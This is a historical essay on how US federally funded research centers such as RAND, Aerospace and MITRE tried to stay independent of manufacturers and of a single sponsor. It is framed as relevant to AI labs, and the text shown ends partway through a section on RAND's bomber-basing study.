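# How RAND and other federally funded research centers tried to stay independent of a single sponsor, and whether AI labs could do the same

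## What these research centers are and the two ways their judgment can be bent

A federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC, is a research organization that a private contractor, usually a university or a nonprofit corporation, runs for a US government agency under a long-term agreement. Some of these centers design nuclear weapons or operate telescopes. Others write studies, and the best known of these centers are run by the RAND Corporation, whose analysts have worked for the Air Force since 1946. The government pays almost all of the centers' costs and gives them access to files that ordinary contractors do not see. In exchange, the centers accept tight limits on their other business.

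This arrangement is a problem for a center that gives advice, because the agency that wants a frank opinion of its weapons and plans also pays for that opinion. The government and the centers have tried several ways to protect the centers' judgment. Those attempts are newly relevant now that companies developing AI sell to the same military and intelligence customers.

### Why the government went outside its own ranks

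Before the Second World War, Washington funded very little science apart from agriculture, according to *The Rise of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (Dale and Moy, 2000). It had done its First World War research in its own laboratories, but during the Second a civilian agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, oversaw about $500 million in contracts with universities and companies. This work gave the government radar, the proximity fuze and mass-produced penicillin. Scientists also took up operations research, which used mathematics to improve how forces fight, for instance when hunting submarines. When the war ended, most of the scientists wanted to return to their universities, but the military services wanted to keep some of them.

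On October 1, 1945, the Army Air Forces, soon to become the separate Air Force, held a conference on setting up a permanent research project. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (1995), a background paper for Congress, the planners concluded that civil service salaries and personnel rules would keep them from assembling a first-rate scientific group, that scientists would be hard to recruit to a project the military ran directly, and that a university probably would not want such secret work. So they decided to attach the project to an existing firm and to put it far from Washington, out of reach of routine requests. Project RAND began the next year inside the Douglas Aircraft Company.

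Dale and Moy find the same motives elsewhere. The Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the wartime bomb laboratories, could both have turned their research groups into government laboratories. They chose not to, largely because most of the scientists did not want to join the military or the civil service and preferred the freedom and pay of universities and industry. The House Appropriations Committee complained that contracts with nonprofits were often "merely a subterfuge" for escaping civil service salary scales. The charge had some substance, since the Office of Technology Assessment describes the pay gap as intentional from the outset and says it put people side by side on the same project at very different salaries.

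Candor was also a concern. Government employees and officers may find it hard to judge equipment that their own boss ordered. An outside analyst is free of the chain of command, but one who works for a manufacturer may have something to sell. If the government wanted candid assessments, it needed an organization independent of both the chain of command and industry.

Only this last reason, the wish for distance from industry, explains why the centers are nonprofits that manufacture nothing, since any company could have paid scientists well and kept officers out of the laboratory. That wish took hold late; the Office of Technology Assessment describes it as a second theme, which had emerged by 1960. MITRE's *FFRDCs*, a primer by a nonprofit that runs six of the centers, instead presents a skilled workforce and distance from commerce as two founding needs. The chronology supports the Office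 of Technology Assessment's account, because a service that had put distance from industry first would probably not have started its main study group inside an aircraft company.

### Sponsors and the three types of center

Every FFRDC has a sponsor. *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten text of the government's purchasing rules, defines the sponsor as the agency that manages, monitors and funds the center and is responsible for its overall use. A written sponsoring agreement sets the center's purpose and limits. It runs for up to five years, and the agency can renew it after a review. According to the Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers*, the sponsor of a Pentagon center approves all the center's work and conducts the five-year review.

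The government sorts the centers into three types, which Gallo (2026) sets out in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a report of the Congressional Research Service:

- A research and development laboratory develops new technology and builds prototypes. Lincoln Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has run since 1951, began with air defense and still works on surveillance and communications.
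- A study and analysis center gives advice on policy, strategy and the choice among alternatives. RAND's Project AIR FORCE is the standard example.
- A systems engineering center helps an agency to specify, oversee and test complex systems that other companies build. The Aerospace Corporation does this for the Air Force's satellites and launch vehicles.

The types of center differ in how easily an outsider can check their work. A prototype radar can be tested by seeing whether it detects an aircraft. A study that recommends one bomber force over another has no such test, at least not before a war, so its value depends largely on trust in the people who wrote it.

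Five nonprofit corporations matter most to the history of independent advice. The contractors and sponsors in the table come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026), and the center types come from the Pentagon's own classification.

| Corporation | FFRDCs it runs | Its Pentagon centers, by type | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
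| RAND | 4 | Project AIR FORCE, Arroyo Center, National Defense Research Institute (all study and analysis) | Air Force, Army, Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| Institute for Defense Analyses | 3 | Systems and Analyses Center (study and analysis); Center for Communications and Computing (laboratory) | Office of the Secretary of Defense; National Security Agency |
| CNA Corporation | 1 | Center for Naval Analyses (study and analysis) | Navy |
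| MITRE | 6 | National Security Engineering Center (systems engineering) | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| Aerospace | 1 | Aerospace FFRDC (systems engineering) | Air Force |

RAND is a corporation that runs several FFRDCs, not an FFRDC itself. Its fourth is a center for the Department of Homeland Security. RAND may also do other work, because the ban on competing for federal contracts applies to the centers but not to their parent corporation. MITRE's other five centers serve civilian agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration and the Internal Revenue Service. The Center for Naval Analyses is at the opposite extreme. It is the only center its parent corporation runs, and its sponsor is a single military department. It grew out of the Navy's wartime anti-submarine group, which Admiral Ernest King wanted to keep in 1945.

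The Pentagon sponsored more than 70 centers at one time or another between the start of the Second World War and 1991, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The number peaked at 43 in fiscal 1961, fell to six by 1978, recovered to ten in 1984 and is ten today. (The paper's summary puts the peak in 1972, but its year-by-year list has only 13 Pentagon centers in that year.) Most of the centers that left the list stayed open. Some became university-affiliated research centers, a related type with more freedom to compete for work, and others, as MITRE explains, gave up their federally funded status so that they could compete with industry.

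The number of centers across the government peaked at 74 in 1969. As of February 2026 there were 41 under 12 agencies, according to Gallo: 26 laboratories, 10 study and analysis centers and 5 systems engineering centers. They spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, 98.4 percent of it federal money, as the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* shows. The Department of Energy supplied $18.2 billion and the Department of Defense $7.1 billion.

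Little of this money goes to advice. None of the twelve centers that spent more than $1 billion each is a study and analysis center. Congress caps the technical staff time that the Pentagon may buy from its ten centers, currently at 6,053 staff-years. The Pentagon allots 1,148 of those, less than a fifth, to its five study centers. The system faces no obvious threat. *OUSW(R&E) Publishes Findings, Recommendations on DOW R&D Reform* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a 90-day Pentagon review of military research, including the FFRDCs, found the enterprise "fundamentally sound" but poorly connected.

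### Conflict of interest and sponsor dependence

A contractor has an organizational conflict of interest when its other business or its access to information could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage. A missile builder that advises the Air Force on how many missiles to buy has such a conflict. So does a consultant that reads a rival's confidential designs while preparing its own bid.

Sponsor dependence means relying on one customer for money or access, so that displeasing that customer threatens the organization. Even a charity that sells no product and makes no profit can suffer from it.

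Suppose the Navy asks a radar manufacturer whether its ships need a new radar, and the manufacturer, which hopes to build it, says yes. Congress objects, so the Navy takes the question to a nonprofit institute that makes nothing and whose analysts own no shares in radar companies. This removes the conflict of interest, but the institute gets nine-tenths of its income from the office that proposed the radar, and its contract expires in the spring. An analyst who finds the radar useless has to consider that saying so plainly could endanger forty colleagues' jobs. The report may still favor the radar, even though nobody at the institute would profit from the sale.

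In 1961, the Army replaced a research center after failing to get its director removed. Johns Hopkins University had run the Army's Operations Research Office since 1948, and the office sold no weapons. Many of its researchers thought they should explore all aspects of warfare, but according to the Office of Technology Assessment, the Army mainly wanted help with logistics and supply. Relations stayed poor. When the Army pressed the university to remove the director, Ellis Johnson, the university refused, and the two agreed to end the contract. The Army then set up the Research Analysis Corporation, or RAC, which a senior researcher joked stood for "Relax and Cooperate." The Army transferred the staff to the new organization at the same salaries, along with the research program and the leases.

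The episode shows that a university with a good reputation and no hardware to sell could not protect its director or its contract once the only customer lost patience. It does not prove that the Army suppressed any particular finding, and the Office of Technology Assessment judged that the new corporation could do its work as well as the old office had.

Dependence on a sponsor may also bend a center's judgment without a dismissal. Herman Kahn, who left RAND and founded the Hudson Institute in 1961, said in interviews that he worried RAND was becoming a captive of its client. He was by then running a competing institute, so his remark calls for some caution, but the worry is a natural one. Analysts who know what the client wants to hear can soften a conclusion or avoid a question without anyone outside finding out.

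The usual rules against conflicts of interest tend to make a center more dependent on its sponsor. A center that may not manufacture, take commercial clients or compete for federal work has few other sources of money if its sponsor leaves. In fiscal 1994, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's history, the Pentagon supplied all of the Center for Naval Analyses' $50 million and $363 million of Aerospace's $379 million. RAND was less dependent, with about $68 million of its $108 million coming from the Pentagon through its three defense centers. Dependence was even part of the official description of an FFRDC, since the government's 1984 policy said such a center should generally get at least 70 percent of its financial support from the government, usually with one agency predominating.

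Defenders of the model reply that a long relationship makes an adviser braver. *FAR Overhaul* encourages long-term ties partly to help centers stay objective and independent. This makes sense, because a center that expects to be in business in ten years can risk annoying its sponsor now. The Office of Technology Assessment goes further, holding that a center's standing as an honest broker depends at least as much on its insulation from its customers as on its insulation from industry. But Johns Hopkins found that a long contract helps only while the sponsor intends to keep it.

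More specific protection has to come from how a center is funded. By 1995, much of the funding for RAND's Arroyo Center came through a separate line in the defense budget. The Army officials who decided on that funding were not all the same people who received the studies, so a general who disliked one study did not necessarily control the money for the next.

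## Separating advisers from manufacturers: RAND, Aerospace and MITRE

The simplest way to deal with an adviser's conflict of interest is to take the adviser out of the company that builds the product. The Air Force did this with RAND in 1948 and on a much larger scale in 1960, when it replaced the company that directed its missile program. In both cases it had first put its advisers inside a business because a business could start quickly.

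### RAND leaves Douglas Aircraft

On March 2, 1946, the Army Air Forces gave Douglas Aircraft a $10 million contract to study intercontinental warfare and recommend techniques and equipment for it. Douglas was a convenient choice because General H. H. Arnold, who commanded the air forces, was close to the company's president, Donald Douglas, and one of Arnold's sons had married Douglas's daughter. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the government expected other aircraft companies to take part in the project, and RAND subcontracted some work to Boeing and Northrop.

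The other companies were suspicious all the same, because analysts on Douglas's payroll were telling the air forces which kinds of weapons to prefer, and Douglas hoped to build them. In May 1947 the project moved to its own offices in Santa Monica, but the analysts still worked for Douglas.

Douglas also wanted to be rid of the project. Its managers believed that the government, anxious to look even-handed, had withheld contracts that Douglas would otherwise have won, so the company had no reason to resist a separation. The Office of Technology Assessment names no particular contract, so it is hard to tell how much business Douglas lost.

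The RAND Corporation's articles of incorporation date from May 14, 1948. Its staff, by then about 300 people, stayed with Douglas until the Air Force signed a contract with the new corporation in November. As a nonprofit, RAND had no shareholders to supply working capital, so the Ford Foundation helped provide it. Philanthropy Roundtable's *RAND Corporation* describes an interest-free loan of $1 million plus a guarantee on a private bank loan, while another Philanthropy Roundtable account puts the two loans at $1 million in total. In either version, the start-up money came from neither a manufacturer nor the Air Force. The foundation enlarged its loan in 1952 so that RAND could diversify its research.

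RAND protected its new position by declining to take part in analyses that could lead the Air Force to award a contract to a particular company. Such work would have meant judging companies' proposals against one another. An Air Force study criticized this refusal as early as 1952. As a center that wrote studies, RAND could stay out of these decisions, but the Air Force still needed technical help to make them.

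The Air Force also didn't apply the lesson of Douglas consistently. In September 1957 it hired Melpar, a company that made test equipment and sold it to the Defense Department, to run an office that would help plan future weapons. Melpar tried to keep the analysts physically and organizationally apart from its other employees, but other companies and the Air Force's own research command still objected. In July 1958, RAND helped turn the core of the group into a nonprofit called Analytic Services.

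### Ramo-Wooldridge and the hardware ban

The larger case began in February 1954, when a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann told the Air Force that it could have an intercontinental ballistic missile by 1960. The committee thought this would take a radical reorganization that put an unusually able group of scientists and engineers in charge of the whole project. The Air Force gave the job to the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation, which Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge had founded in September 1953 after leaving Hughes Aircraft. Ramo recalled in *NASA Oral History* (1999) that both men had served on von Neumann's committee.

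The U.S. Air Force's *Report of the Secretary of the Air Force Management Study Committee* (1960) includes a history of that decision. The obvious alternative was to put an aircraft company in charge, probably Convair, which was already working on the Atlas missile. Von Neumann's advisers unanimously opposed this in July 1954 because they thought no aircraft company had enough scientific depth. An Air Force study the next month added that Convair and its rivals had too much other work and would struggle to recruit leading scientists. It also said that Ramo-Wooldridge's judgments should be more objective because the company had no missile to sell. The Air Force approved the arrangement in September.

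The Air Force called the job "systems engineering and technical direction." Ramo-Wooldridge designed the missile as a whole, set specifications for the parts, and directed the companies that built them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’* (1961) compares this to the work of an architect, who has to make the plumbing, heating and structure fit together. If the payload cannot shrink, for example, someone has to tell the engine builder to make a bigger engine. Even routine engineering decisions affected companies' costs, because a change like this could make one contractor's work harder and another's easier.

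In return for this authority, Ramo-Wooldridge accepted a hardware ban, a rule that an organization advising on a system may not build or sell it. The company could not develop or produce the missile or any of its components.

The ban did not bind Thompson Products, the maker of automobile and aircraft parts that financed Ramo-Wooldridge and also made missile components. According to Hromas (2008), in *The Legacy of TRW and Space Park*, Thompson controlled 49 percent of the new company's common stock and the two founders controlled the rest. The ban also covered only missile hardware. Hromas credits the company's missile organization with building two satellites, launched in 1958 and 1959, while it was still directing the missile program.

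Meanwhile the Air Force gave the company access to government plans and to other contractors' confidential data, and the company took part in evaluating their bids. Every Saturday morning Ramo and General Bernard Schriever, who ran the program, spent three hours in a room full of charts. Some of the charts showed how many engineers each major contractor had assigned to the program. When the number at one company suddenly rose, Ramo remembered, they knew that it had just lost a project somewhere else, which would have been useful information for any competitor.

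A great deal of money depended on these relationships. According to GAO's *Findings Resulting from Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960), an audit for Congress, the ballistic missile program was the largest single military program the United States had undertaken. It involved more than 30 major contractors, and the Air Force had committed about $7 billion to it by May 1960.

### The case against Space Technology Laboratories

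Ramo-Wooldridge's missile staff grew from 170 in 1954 to 1,961 in 1957. In late 1957 this part of the company became Space Technology Laboratories (STL). Ramo later said that he had incorporated the name well before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik that October, and that his directors had already approved buying land and building facilities to manufacture spacecraft. He announced the new name on the Monday after the launch.

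Two days later Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, telephoned to suggest changing the name back, because the new one made the managers of the nation's most urgent missile program look distracted by space. By Ramo's account, Quarles conceded that "you're a private company. I can't tell you what to do." Ramo kept the new name. He told the story more than forty years later, as a joke at Quarles's expense, but it also shows that the Air Force's chief technical adviser had business plans the Pentagon did not control.

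On October 31, 1958, Thompson Products and Ramo-Wooldridge merged into Thompson Ramo Wooldridge, later shortened to TRW. STL became a separate subsidiary with its own board, chaired by General Jimmy Doolittle. In 1959 TRW moved its other electronics divisions to a different site, partly to keep them apart from STL. These barriers did not quiet the critics (Gruntman, *TRW and The Aerospace Corporation*, 2004). TRW still owned all of STL, and TRW made and sold hardware.

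A House subcommittee on military operations collected the industry's complaints. Contractors disliked having to show their technical data to STL. They regarded the hardware ban as temporary and expected the company to eventually use what it had learned to compete with them. The subcommittee thought they had reason to worry. Thompson saw Ramo-Wooldridge as its way into new fields of production, and Ramo-Wooldridge's executives knew that hardware was where most of the profit lay.

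These were mostly complaints about what STL might do later. Neither Air & Space Forces Magazine nor the Office of Technology Assessment describes a decision in which STL favored its parent. But as the second part of the magazine's series pointed out, a profit-making company could make an honest decision and still be accused of serving itself. If the other contractors stopped trusting its rulings, the whole program would suffer.

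Ramo defended STL before the subcommittee in 1959. He argued that the company was different from other profit-making companies because it did only engineering, technical direction and laboratory work and had no factory. TRW had invested in it, so it needed a reasonable return. STL also had a good record. The Atlas and Thor missiles had both flown successfully by the end of 1957, and the subcommittee agreed that STL had done an important job. GAO, however, criticized the Air Force's management of the program. It found, for example, that the Air Force had tried to fly Thor missiles more than a year before testing an assembled one on the ground. GAO did not say that a conflict of interest had caused the trouble.

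In September 1959, the House Government Operations Committee's *Organization and Management of Missile Programs* concluded that STL had to become a nonprofit if it was to have any future with the Air Force. The committee reasoned that the Air Force had really been paying for the talents of a few top executives, and that such people would naturally want to expand their company and increase its profit. STL openly wanted to expand. It also complained that its profits on the Air Force work were low, and the committee agreed that they were.

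This last point was a weakness in the hardware ban itself. A company that earns little from giving advice and sees others earn much more from manufacturing has a strong reason to want the ban lifted. The committee hoped that a nonprofit would replace the drive for profit with "a quieter sense of dedication to scientific pursuits and government service."

The secretary of the Air Force had meanwhile asked a second group, led by Clark Millikan of the California Institute of Technology, to study the problem. The group, which included executives from Bell Telephone Laboratories, Bendix and Hughes Aircraft, reported in January 1960. Like the House committee, it thought the 1954 arrangement had worked extremely well. But STL had grown far beyond the original plan, partly because the Air Force kept giving it extra tasks. Many people now feared that the Air Force was acquiring its own "arsenal",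 which would develop and produce weapons in place of private industry.

Millikan's group wanted the Air Force to keep an outside adviser for four tasks: planning ahead, sketching the initial design of a system, evaluating contractors' proposals, and monitoring their progress. Industry would eventually take over the detailed direction of particular missiles. The adviser had to be "basically non-competitive," and the group counted experimental systems and new technical approaches as competition, as well as production hardware. This was much stricter than the 1954 ban and would presumably have ruled out STL's satellites.

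The group also described a drawback of using a nonprofit, in notes that not all of its members endorsed. The Air Force could limit a commercial company's growth through the fee it negotiated for each project. It would have no such automatic check on a nonprofit, so it would have to watch the workload and staffing constantly.

### The founding of Aerospace

The House committee had wanted STL to become a nonprofit, but TRW did not want to give it up. The Air Force therefore asked a committee of private citizens to organize a new corporation, the Aerospace Corporation, which was established in California on June 3, 1960.

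At first Aerospace had a board, a contract and responsibility for much of the nation's missile and space program, but no staff or buildings. The Air Force gave it $1 million on June 9 and advanced it another $5 million the next day. Aerospace therefore did not have to ask a foundation for capital, as RAND had done, but it depended on its sponsor from its first week, while RAND had started with some money from elsewhere.

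The staff grew from 15 at the end of the first month to more than 1,700 after six months. Most came from STL, but sources disagree on how many. Hromas says 1,700 of STL's 3,680 employees transferred. The Office of Technology Assessment gives 1,700 as Aerospace's total and says three-quarters came from STL, or about 1,300 people. Gruntman also treats 1,700 as the total, so the lower estimate is more likely. Aerospace bought STL's newly finished research center in El Segundo as well.

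The tasks moved more gradually. Aerospace took over advance planning, initial design, the evaluation of proposals and technical oversight, much as Millikan's group had recommended. To avoid disruption, it hired STL as a subcontractor until it could do the work itself. The Air Force also required manufacturers, by contract, to give Aerospace access to their facilities, staff and information. They had to be as open with Aerospace as they had been with STL, but Aerospace had no parent company that could use the information to win contracts.

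TRW also benefited from the change. It had been unhappy with the limits on the hardware it could bid for, and STL could now compete for spacecraft contracts because it no longer directed the Air Force's program. TRW bought 110 acres in Redondo Beach in 1960 and began building there that December. It later produced the Defense Support Program satellites, which watch for missile launches, and the deep-space probes Pioneer 10 and 11.

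The other contractors' fear came partly true. STL became a formidable competitor, and its engineers still knew what they had seen of other companies' work since 1954. Separation could prevent new conflicts of interest, but it could not undo any advantage STL had already gained. Many of the people at Aerospace who would evaluate TRW's proposals had also recently worked for TRW. The histories report no favoritism as a result, and the connection would have weakened as Aerospace hired other people.

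In 1961 Max Golden, the Air Force's general counsel, said that the Air Force had first concentrated technical direction in a single manufacturer, then separated that role from hardware production, and finally from the profit motive. His summary makes the process sound more deliberate than it was. The Air Force took the last step with STL only after Congress pressed it to, although it had already been creating nonprofits for similar work for several years.

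### MITRE's route out of a university

One of those nonprofits was MITRE, which began in 1958 with staff from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The laboratory had been developing SAGE, an air defense system that linked radars and interceptors through computers. By the late 1950s the work was shifting from research to putting the system into operation across the continent, which MIT considered a distraction from the laboratory's scientific mission. The Air Force lacked the expertise to do the job alone and, because of potential conflicts of interest, did not want to give it to a for-profit company.

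The Air Force had made a similar choice the year before. The RAND division that trained SAGE's operators and wrote the system's computer programs had grown to twice the size of the rest of RAND. The Air Force rejected a proposal to turn the division into a commercial company, again citing conflicts of interest, and it became a nonprofit, the System Development Corporation, in December 1957.

MITRE could advise on how electronic systems should fit together, but it could not design or manufacture products. Its president, C. W. Halligan, conceded that industry might be capable of the necessary objectivity, but he said companies would tend to doubt an evaluation by a competitor.

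MITRE's separation was much easier than STL's. MIT had no profits to lose and was glad to give up the work, so nobody had to force it to. MITRE soon found other customers. It began working on air traffic control for the Federal Aviation Administration in 1959 and for NASA in 1966, and in 1968 its board amended its charter to allow work outside the federal government. Private companies complained that research centers with a protected position were taking their business.

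In 1976 the Pentagon's director of research, Malcolm Currie, proposed a second separation, this time within MITRE. Its defense work on command and communications systems would become a separate center in Bedford, Massachusetts, and its other work would move to McLean, Virginia. Congress accepted the plan, and the Pentagon carried out most of it, although some defense work stayed in McLean. Bedford could now work only for the Defense Department, which also told Aerospace to give up its civilian projects. These changes made it easier to see which work had special status, but left both organizations' defense centers with fewer customers.

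### The House investigates Aerospace

Aerospace was created because of one House committee, but other House committees soon attacked it. In 1961 the Appropriations Committee said its salaries and overhead were too high and its planned staff too large. The committee recommended cutting Aerospace's budget for the next year from $35.2 million to $30.2 million and imposed a ceiling that only the committee could raise.

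Industry was still unhappy too. At a House hearing that May, members discussed complaints that organizations like Aerospace were "meddlers in the weapon-building process" and poached scarce engineers. Aerospace could never become a competitor in the way STL had threatened to, so the complaints suggest that manufacturers also disliked having an outsider look over their work, and that some of their earlier hostility had little to do with conflicts of interest.

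The Air Force responded in late 1961, when Secretary Eugene Zuckert issued a policy that imposed strict monitoring on five of its nonprofits, including RAND, MITRE and Aerospace. Some protested that the policy was too severe. An Air Force official replied that the nonprofits were not ordinary contractors and that the policy would remove doubts about their dedication to the public interest.

The most thorough inquiry came in 1964 and 1965, when a House Armed Services subcommittee under Porter Hardy of Virginia examined Aerospace's accounts. It held four days of hearings in May 1965 and published its findings that August in *Aerospace Corporation, study of fiscal and management policy and control* (1965). According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the members looked at salaries, sick leave, moving costs, land, buildings and the corporation's fee. They did not try to evaluate its technical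 work, and the Air Force strongly supported Aerospace throughout.

The fee was a payment on top of the cost of the contracted work, and Aerospace had some discretion over how to spend it. The nonprofit had no investors and could not sell products, so it had few other ways to pay for buildings or for research that nobody had ordered. But the fee was public money, and Congress had reason to ask whether Aerospace was spending it well.

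After the hearings, Congress passed a law that required Aerospace to get congressional approval before buying buildings or land, even with its own funds. When Aerospace next needed a building, in the 1970s, the approval took two years. The argument over the fee continued. Thirty years after Hardy's investigation, GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1995) examined how Aerospace had used a fee of $15.5 million.

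### An adviser with nothing to sell and one main customer

Separation did solve the problem that had brought down STL. Aerospace can inspect competing manufacturers' work without being a potential competitor itself, and it has kept that role for more than sixty years. According to its own *The History Of Aerospace*, the corporation has recently helped certify rockets from rival companies, including the Falcon 9, Falcon Heavy and Vulcan Centaur.

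Golden described Aerospace in 1961 as "an impartial and disinterested check on the work of other contractors." That is a fair description when the Air Force is choosing between two companies' engines, since Aerospace has no engine to sell. It is less convincing when the Air Force is deciding whether it needs the rocket at all. Aerospace's staff and budget depend on how many missile and space projects the Air Force pursues, and a hardware ban doesn't change that. An Aerospace engineer can safely criticize a contractor's design, but takes more of a risk in telling the Air Force that the whole program is a mistake.

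## Freedom within the contract: RAND's early clashes with the Air Force

After 1948 RAND had no manufacturer to please, but the Air Force supplied most of its money until 1962, according to Hounshell's *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (1997). RAND's main protection from the Air Force was its contract, which let analysts choose many of their own subjects. They used this freedom to tell the Air Force, which was run by pilots, that it wanted the wrong bombers and based them in the wrong places. The Air Force often objected and sometimes delayed a report, but it continued to fund RAND.

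### The terms of the contract

An ordinary study contract specifies what the contractor will study and when it will report. RAND's 1946 contract covered "a program of study and research on the broad subject of intercontinental warfare," excluding only surface warfare, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The office of General Curtis LeMay, then the air staff's head of research, wrote the statement of work, which called for RAND to recommend "preferred" techniques and equipment. RAND told an Air Force audience in about 1955 that "preferred" was the key word. Its analysts interpreted the word as an economist would, to mean the weapon that did a given job at the lowest cost or added the most capability for a given budget. By that standard, the fastest or highest-flying aircraft could easily lose.

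Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World* describes two unusual rights that the agreement also gave RAND. RAND could start its own research, and it could turn down Air Force requests that it thought did not suit its staff's strengths. The first right let analysts take up questions that no officer had thought of or wanted to raise. The second was meant to keep RAND from becoming a pool of spare staff for headquarters, though it did not let RAND refuse work merely because it disliked it.

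General Arnold pledged the project $10 million of the $30 million left in his wartime research budget. According to American Heritage's *Scientists At War*, that was enough to run the group for a few years without pressure to show results too early. A group that has to justify itself every year will tend to choose short studies that please its funders. But Arnold's money was a single sum, and once RAND had spent it, its ability to take on longer studies depended on the Air Force continuing to sign contracts.

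RAND's distance from Washington was supposed to keep away routine requests, and it probably did, but RAND and the Air Force still worked closely. By the mid-1950s, one of RAND's two associate directors worked permanently in Washington, in constant contact with Air Force headquarters, and RAND's offices received about 35 visitors a day. *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996), a RAND anniversary volume, lists among the founders' principles that analysts should have ready access to decision makers, while their work stayed "safeguarded from service doctrine and advocacy."

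### Starting studies and refusing them

RAND's freedom from pressure for early results lasted about two months before its sponsor's needs intruded. In 1946 LeMay learned that the Navy had commissioned two contractors to report on satellites, and he asked RAND for a feasibility study within three weeks. RAND finished the study, its first report, two days ahead of the Navy's document. The report later became deservedly famous for its foresight, but it was also a rush job meant to stop the Navy from getting into space first.

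RAND used its right to refuse. In the early 1950s several senior officials and Air Force officers, along with some members of von Neumann's missile committee, sounded out RAND's head, Franklin Collbohm, about taking on the systems engineering of the intercontinental missile, a job that later went to Ramo-Wooldridge. Collbohm, a former Douglas engineer who led RAND until 1967, turned it down at once because he thought it would change RAND unacceptably. Bruno Augenstein, one of RAND's leading missile analysts, recalled that some colleagues thought Collbohm was overstating the danger. After what happened to Space Technology Laboratories, his caution looks sensible, and RAND does not seem to have suffered for refusing.

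RAND also tried to refuse a second request and failed. In about 1953 the Air Force asked it to study logistics, the supply and maintenance of Air Force units. RAND had almost no competence in the field and recommended that another organization do the work. Its right to decline covered exactly this kind of request. But the Air Force, RAND told its audience, made "such compelling arguments that we were forced to reconsider," and RAND set up a logistics program. The arguments may have been good, and RAND soon expected useful results. Still, the two cases suggest that the right to decline was partly a right to bargain, and that the outcome depended on how badly the Air Force wanted the work.

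The Air Force could also take work elsewhere. In 1948 RAND expanded its research on air defense, but the Air Force decided that the work RAND was willing and able to do would not meet its needs or schedule. Together with the Army and Navy, it asked MIT for a new laboratory, which became Lincoln Laboratory. RAND continued its background studies of air defense while MIT took on the experimental work.

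It is harder to say how independently RAND chose its subjects. In about 1954 General Nathan Twining, the Air Force chief of staff, set up a Military Advisory Group of senior officers to follow RAND's research and advise him on policy toward it. The group met with RAND twice a year. At about the same time, headquarters asked its main agencies to list long-range problems that RAND might study, and RAND had already begun or scheduled work on most of them. RAND offered this as evidence that it understood what the Air Force needed. The overlap could also mean that an organization in daily contact with its sponsor ends up asking the sponsor's questions without being ordered to.

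The clearest example of a study RAND started on its own initiative was about the hydrogen bomb. In 1951 Ernst Plesset, who ran the physics division, heard from contacts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory that the bomb looked feasible. He proposed to Collbohm that a few analysts work out what it would do, so that RAND would have a briefing ready when Los Alamos announced the news. Plesset recruited the economist Charles Hitch, the engineer James Lipp and the strategist Bernard Brodie. They drew circles showing how far the blast, heat and radiation would reach, and laid them over maps of cities, factories and battlefields.

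They calculated that 55 bombs of 20 megatons each would wipe out the 50 largest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people. Hitch and Brodie looked for a way to hit industry while sparing civilians, but they still estimated ten or eleven million deaths. Lipp left the project after three weeks because he could not bear the work. Brodie concluded that bombing targets inside the Soviet Union could no longer serve any rational purpose, since the Soviets would reply in kind and the exchange would be national suicide.

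Brodie's conclusion challenged the Air Force's most important mission, yet officials in Washington loved the briefing. By March 1952 the secretaries of defense and state had both heard it. Officials may have liked it partly because Plesset, Hitch and Brodie all agreed that the United States had to build the bomb. Brodie joked in a letter to an Air Force general that he and Plesset were on the road advertising "the merits of Supersuds Soap." A general could be impressed by the weapon and pay little attention to Brodie's doubts about using it.

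### Paxson's bombing study

RAND's first big clash with Air Force pilots was over a study of how to bomb the Soviet Union, led by the mathematician Edwin Paxson. Paxson called his method systems analysis. Wartime operations researchers had looked for better ways to use existing equipment. Paxson wanted to choose the equipment as well, by comparing whole combinations of aircraft, bombs and tactics. His team calculated results for more than 400,000 configurations of bombers and bombs, and finished soon after the 1949 discovery that the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb.

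To rank so many combinations, the team assumed a campaign of a single strike and looked for the most damage for the least money. The top-ranked option was a huge fleet of inexpensive, mass-produced bombers much like those of the Second World War. The single-strike assumption favored such a fleet because it hardly mattered whether an aircraft could fly again.

Air Force officers, almost all of them pilots, hated the study. They had hoped for a bomber that would fly far beyond the limits of existing aircraft, and RAND proposed one close to what they already had. The study was also poor. Its measure of success was questionable, and it planned an enormous fleet of atomic bombers while ignoring that the country had very little fissile material for bombs. Hounshell, who relies here on David Jardini's dissertation about RAND, calls the study a debacle.

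The episode is therefore weak evidence that the Air Force rejected unwelcome truths. The Air Force wanted faster aircraft, which gave it a selfish reason to reject the study, but it also had good reasons, and the histories do not separate the two. The episode is better evidence that the Air Force was tolerant, since RAND kept its contract after embarrassing itself in front of its only large customer on the subject that customer cared about most.

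RAND reacted by examining its own methods. Its analysts wrote at length about what they called the specification problem: how to decide exactly what a study should maximize or minimize, and whether anyone could find an optimum for something as uncertain as nuclear war. Their next large analysis, on air defense, also failed to produce a workable general approach. After finishing it in 1951, RAND decided to attempt no more broad systems analyses of air defense and to concentrate on smaller problems whose solutions would bring large benefits.

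RAND retreated to narrower studies mostly for technical reasons, but the change also eased relations with the Air Force, since a study of one component threatens fewer people than a plan for the whole air war. Hounshell finds that the narrower studies, including one on where to base the bombers, were enormously successful.

### Wohlstetter's bomber bases

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND to help it choose sites for new overseas bases. The Air Force's first jet bombers had a short range, so many had to fly from bases near the Soviet Union. Officers expected a list of sites and aircraft assignments that would make an American attack as effective as possible. They assumed they would get enough warning of a Soviet attack to launch their own bombers first.

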